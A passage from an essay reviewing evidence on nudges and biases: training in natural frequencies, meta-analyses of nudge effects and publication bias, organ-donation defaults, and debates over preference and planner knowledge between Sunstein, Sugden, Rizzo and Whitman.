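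Rewriting a problem alone helps much less than training. In 2017 Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined results from 35 articles and estimated that people solve about 4% of such problems when they read probabilities and still only about 24% when they read natural frequencies. Diagrams and simpler descriptions improved performance in both formats. In 2018 Patrick Weber, Karin Binder and Stefan Krauss found that many students who received natural frequencies turned them back into probabilities, which may be a habit they learned at school.

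These experiments also test whether people can calculate an answer, not whether they then make better decisions. A gynaecologist who knows that most women with a positive mammogram do not have cancer still has to explain this to a frightened patient. But the results refute the claim that education cannot correct base-rate neglect. Comparing base-rate neglect to a visual illusion is therefore misleading. Two equal lines can still look unequal after someone measures them, whereas these students learned a method that gave them the right answer.

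It is less clear how far people can learn to avoid other biases. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues describe a high-school history course that taught principles of decision-making through the choices of historical figures. Students improved at both history and decision problems. Older adults are better than younger ones at ignoring money already spent, possibly because they have had more practice at abandoning bad investments, but they are worse at applying complicated decision rules. A single lesson or long experience is therefore unlikely to correct every bias.

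### How much nudges change behaviour

Even if a bias is costly and hard to correct, a nudge is only useful if it works. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 212 studies at the end of 2021. They found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists consider small to medium, but also signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with disappointing results were less likely to be published. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues adjusted for this bias in 2022, the estimated average effect fell to 0.04, which is consistent with no effect.

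Gigerenzer reports that the adjusted analysis found no benefit in any domain. That is true of the averages, but Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied widely, so some nudges may work well even if the typical one does nothing. An average across 212 studies of reminders, labels, smaller plates and pension defaults is little help in judging whether any one of them is worth using.

Trials run by governments avoid much of the problem, because researchers can obtain the results even if they were never published. In *RCTs to Scale*, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) compared nudge studies in academic journals with 126 randomised trials, covering 23 million people, from two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States. These units test changes such as clearer letters and reminders.

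| Source of trials | Average increase in the desired behaviour | Relative to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Academic journals | 8.7 percentage points | 33% higher |
| Government nudge units | 1.4 percentage points | 8% higher |

They estimated that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explained about 70% of the gap. When journals favor significant results, small samples exaggerate published effects because only large estimates reach significance. Suppose that 17.5% of people normally reply to a letter and that a better letter raises this by 1.4 percentage points. In a trial with 500 people in each group, the difference has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so it must reach about 4.7 points to be statistically significant. A journal that printed only significant results would therefore print this trial only if its estimate were more than three times the true effect.

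An increase of 1.4 percentage points can still be worthwhile when changing a letter costs almost nothing. If a million people receive the new letter, 14,000 more will reply. But an effect this small fits poorly with the idea that people are passive decision-makers whom governments can easily steer.

The comparison also excluded changes of default, which can have much larger effects. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that had begun enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. About 86% of them took part, compared with about half of those hired the year before. Later work suggests the long-term benefit is much smaller. In 2024 James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues followed nine American pension plans and took account of workers who changed jobs, withdrew their savings or would have joined later anyway. They estimated that automatic enrolment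 raised long-run saving by only about 0.6% of income.

At least one famous nudge had no sound evidence supporting it. An insurance company's customers appeared to report their mileage more honestly when they signed a pledge at the start of a form instead of the end. In 2021 Uri Simonsohn and two colleagues examined the data and concluded that someone had manipulated them to produce the effect.

### Registered donors and actual donors

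Organ donation shows how a nudge can change the figure officials measure without achieving the result they want. An opt-in rule counts people as potential donors only if they register, whereas an opt-out rule counts them unless they object. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein reported in 2003 that 12% of Germans had agreed to donate under opt-in, while almost 100% of Austrians counted as having agreed under opt-out.

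A transplant requires more than a registered donor. Doctors must identify a suitable donor in time, the hospital must be able to remove and transport the organs, and in practice the family usually makes the final decision. The family can learn what their relative wanted from a signed card, but they may have no idea if he merely failed to opt out.

Gigerenzer cites a 2019 comparison by Adnan Arshad and colleagues of 17 wealthy countries with opt-out rules and 18 with opt-in rules, which found no difference in actual donation. The opt-out countries did average more deceased donors, 20.3 per million people compared with 15.4, but a gap of that size could easily have arisen by chance among 35 countries. The opt-in countries had about three times as many living donors. An earlier study by Alberto Abadie and Sebastien Gay, which adjusted for other differences such as deaths from road accidents,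 found that opt-out countries had 25% to 30% more deceased donors.

Countries that switch from opt-in to opt-out organ donation provide better evidence, because researchers can compare each one with its own past. Mara Dallacker and colleagues followed five such countries in a 2024 study and found that switching increased the number of potential donors but not the number of actual donors. Spain, which has the highest actual donation rate, had an opt-out rule for years before its rate rose substantially. The increase came after the government paid hospitals for the necessary facilities, set up a national transplant network and trained staff to talk to bereaved families.

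This evidence is less damaging to Thaler and Sunstein than Gigerenzer suggests. They blamed inertia for part of the shortage of donors, but in *Nudge* they looked favourably on a different policy, asking people to state their wishes when they renew a driving licence. The family would then at least know the person's stated wishes.

### Defaults without irrationality

Defenders of nudging can make their case without arguing that people are irrational. When a new employee says nothing about the pension plan, her employer must either enrol her or leave her out, so it cannot avoid nudging her.

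Suppose that 1,000 new employees all know what they want and always act on it. The plan suits 700 of them, and joining or leaving it takes an hour of paperwork. If the employer enrols nobody by default, 700 people spend an hour joining, and if it enrols everyone, 300 spend an hour leaving. Automatic enrolment therefore saves 400 hours, even though nobody is biased.

In *Heuristics and Public Policy* (2019), Sanjit Dhami, Ali al-Nowaihi and Cass Sunstein reply to critics who object to nudging because heuristics often work well. They accept that people rely on many heuristics, but argue that the critics seriously misunderstand what nudging involves. Sunstein often compares a nudge to a satnav, which suggests a route without forcing anyone to take it. Nobody considers drivers irrational for using one when they don't know the roads. A default can likewise be good advice from someone who knows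 more about pensions. Craig McKenzie and colleagues found in 2006 that people tend to interpret a default as a recommendation, just as patients can interpret a surgeon's choice of words as one.

This argument applies to defaults, which somebody has to set, but not to optional nudges such as a frightening picture on a bottle of lemonade. Even for defaults, it does not show which one is best. To justify enrolling workers by default, the employer in the example needed to know that 700 of the 1,000 wanted the plan. If most of them had expensive debts to repay first, the same reasoning would favour leaving them out.

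### Knowing what people would choose

Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". The economist Robert Sugden doubts that people always have a settled judgment to appeal to. With Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, he discusses a man who takes cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is (*Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, 2016). Even with unlimited attention and perfect reasoning, the man might still want whatever he saw first. A planner may conclude that he really wants fruit and that the display distracts him, but if his choice involves no reasoning error, correcting errors would not reveal a "true" preference for fruit.

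Sunstein replied to Sugden in 2018 by distinguishing three groups of people. Some already know what they want, and a nudge helps them get it. Others want to stop smoking, for example, and welcome help with their self-control. He conceded that people in the third group would be happy with whatever the nudge led them to choose, so a planner cannot rely on their judgment to decide which nudge to use. Sugden's cafeteria customer belongs in this third group, but a worker who has long intended to join the pension plan and keeps forgetting the form does not.

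Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman (2020), in *Escaping Paternalism*, argue that even when people have settled preferences, policymakers lack the knowledge they would need. They would have to know how strong each bias is, how it interacts with others, how people already compensate for it and how much all this varies between individuals. If impatience makes a man save $100 a month less than he would on reflection, and an exaggerated fear of poverty makes him save $80 more, he ends up only $20 short of his own goal. A nudge that completely cured his impatience would leave him saving $80 too much, four times his original error.

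A nudge can also improve choices on average while affecting the wrong people. *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (2022), by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, reports randomised experiments with health labels on sugary drinks and fuel-economy labels on cars. Both labels shifted choices in the intended direction, but the researchers' model suggested that they might have made consumers worse off overall, because they made people's errors vary more in size. That conclusion depends on an estimate of what each buyer would want if well informed, which is the kind of knowledge Rizzo and Whitman doubt anyone has.

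The objection applies to other policies too. A tax on sugary drinks, a school lesson on nutrition and a decision to do nothing all affect people whose biases and goals a government does not fully know. A nudge still lets people who disagree choose otherwise, if they notice it. Rizzo and Whitman's argument is strongest against detailed attempts to correct individual biases and weakest when policymakers can ask people what they want.

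### Teaching, nudging and changing the rules

Instead of nudging, Gigerenzer proposes teaching people to understand risk so that they can pursue their own goals, an approach Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff call "boosting". He reports that the German chancellery's behavioural science unit has taken this approach since 2015. A person who learns natural frequencies can use them to interpret any test result, whereas a default affects only the decision it is set for.

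Teaching takes more time, however, and the success with natural frequencies may not carry over to everyday decisions. A 2014 meta-analysis by Daniel Fernandes, John Lynch and Richard Netemeyer found that financial education accounted for only 0.1% of the differences in financial behaviour. But when Tim Kaiser and colleagues combined 76 randomised experiments in 2022, they found that such courses improved both knowledge and behaviour. Even a worker who understands compound interest may still never send in the pension form, and her employer has to set some default for that case.

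Some former enthusiasts now think that both approaches focus too much on the individual. Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, who had worked on nudges for years, argued in *The i-Frame and the s-Frame* (2022) that looking for small changes in personal behaviour had distracted researchers and governments from changing laws, prices and institutions. Gigerenzer similarly criticises attempts to explain smoking and obesity by people's short-sightedness while ignoring the tobacco and food industries.

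An employer that offers dominated health plans, like those Loewenstein and other researchers studied, could teach its workers how deductibles work or enrol them by default in the plan that costs less. It could also reprice the plans so that a lower deductible no longer costs more than it could ever save. A worker who misunderstood the menu would then lose much less.
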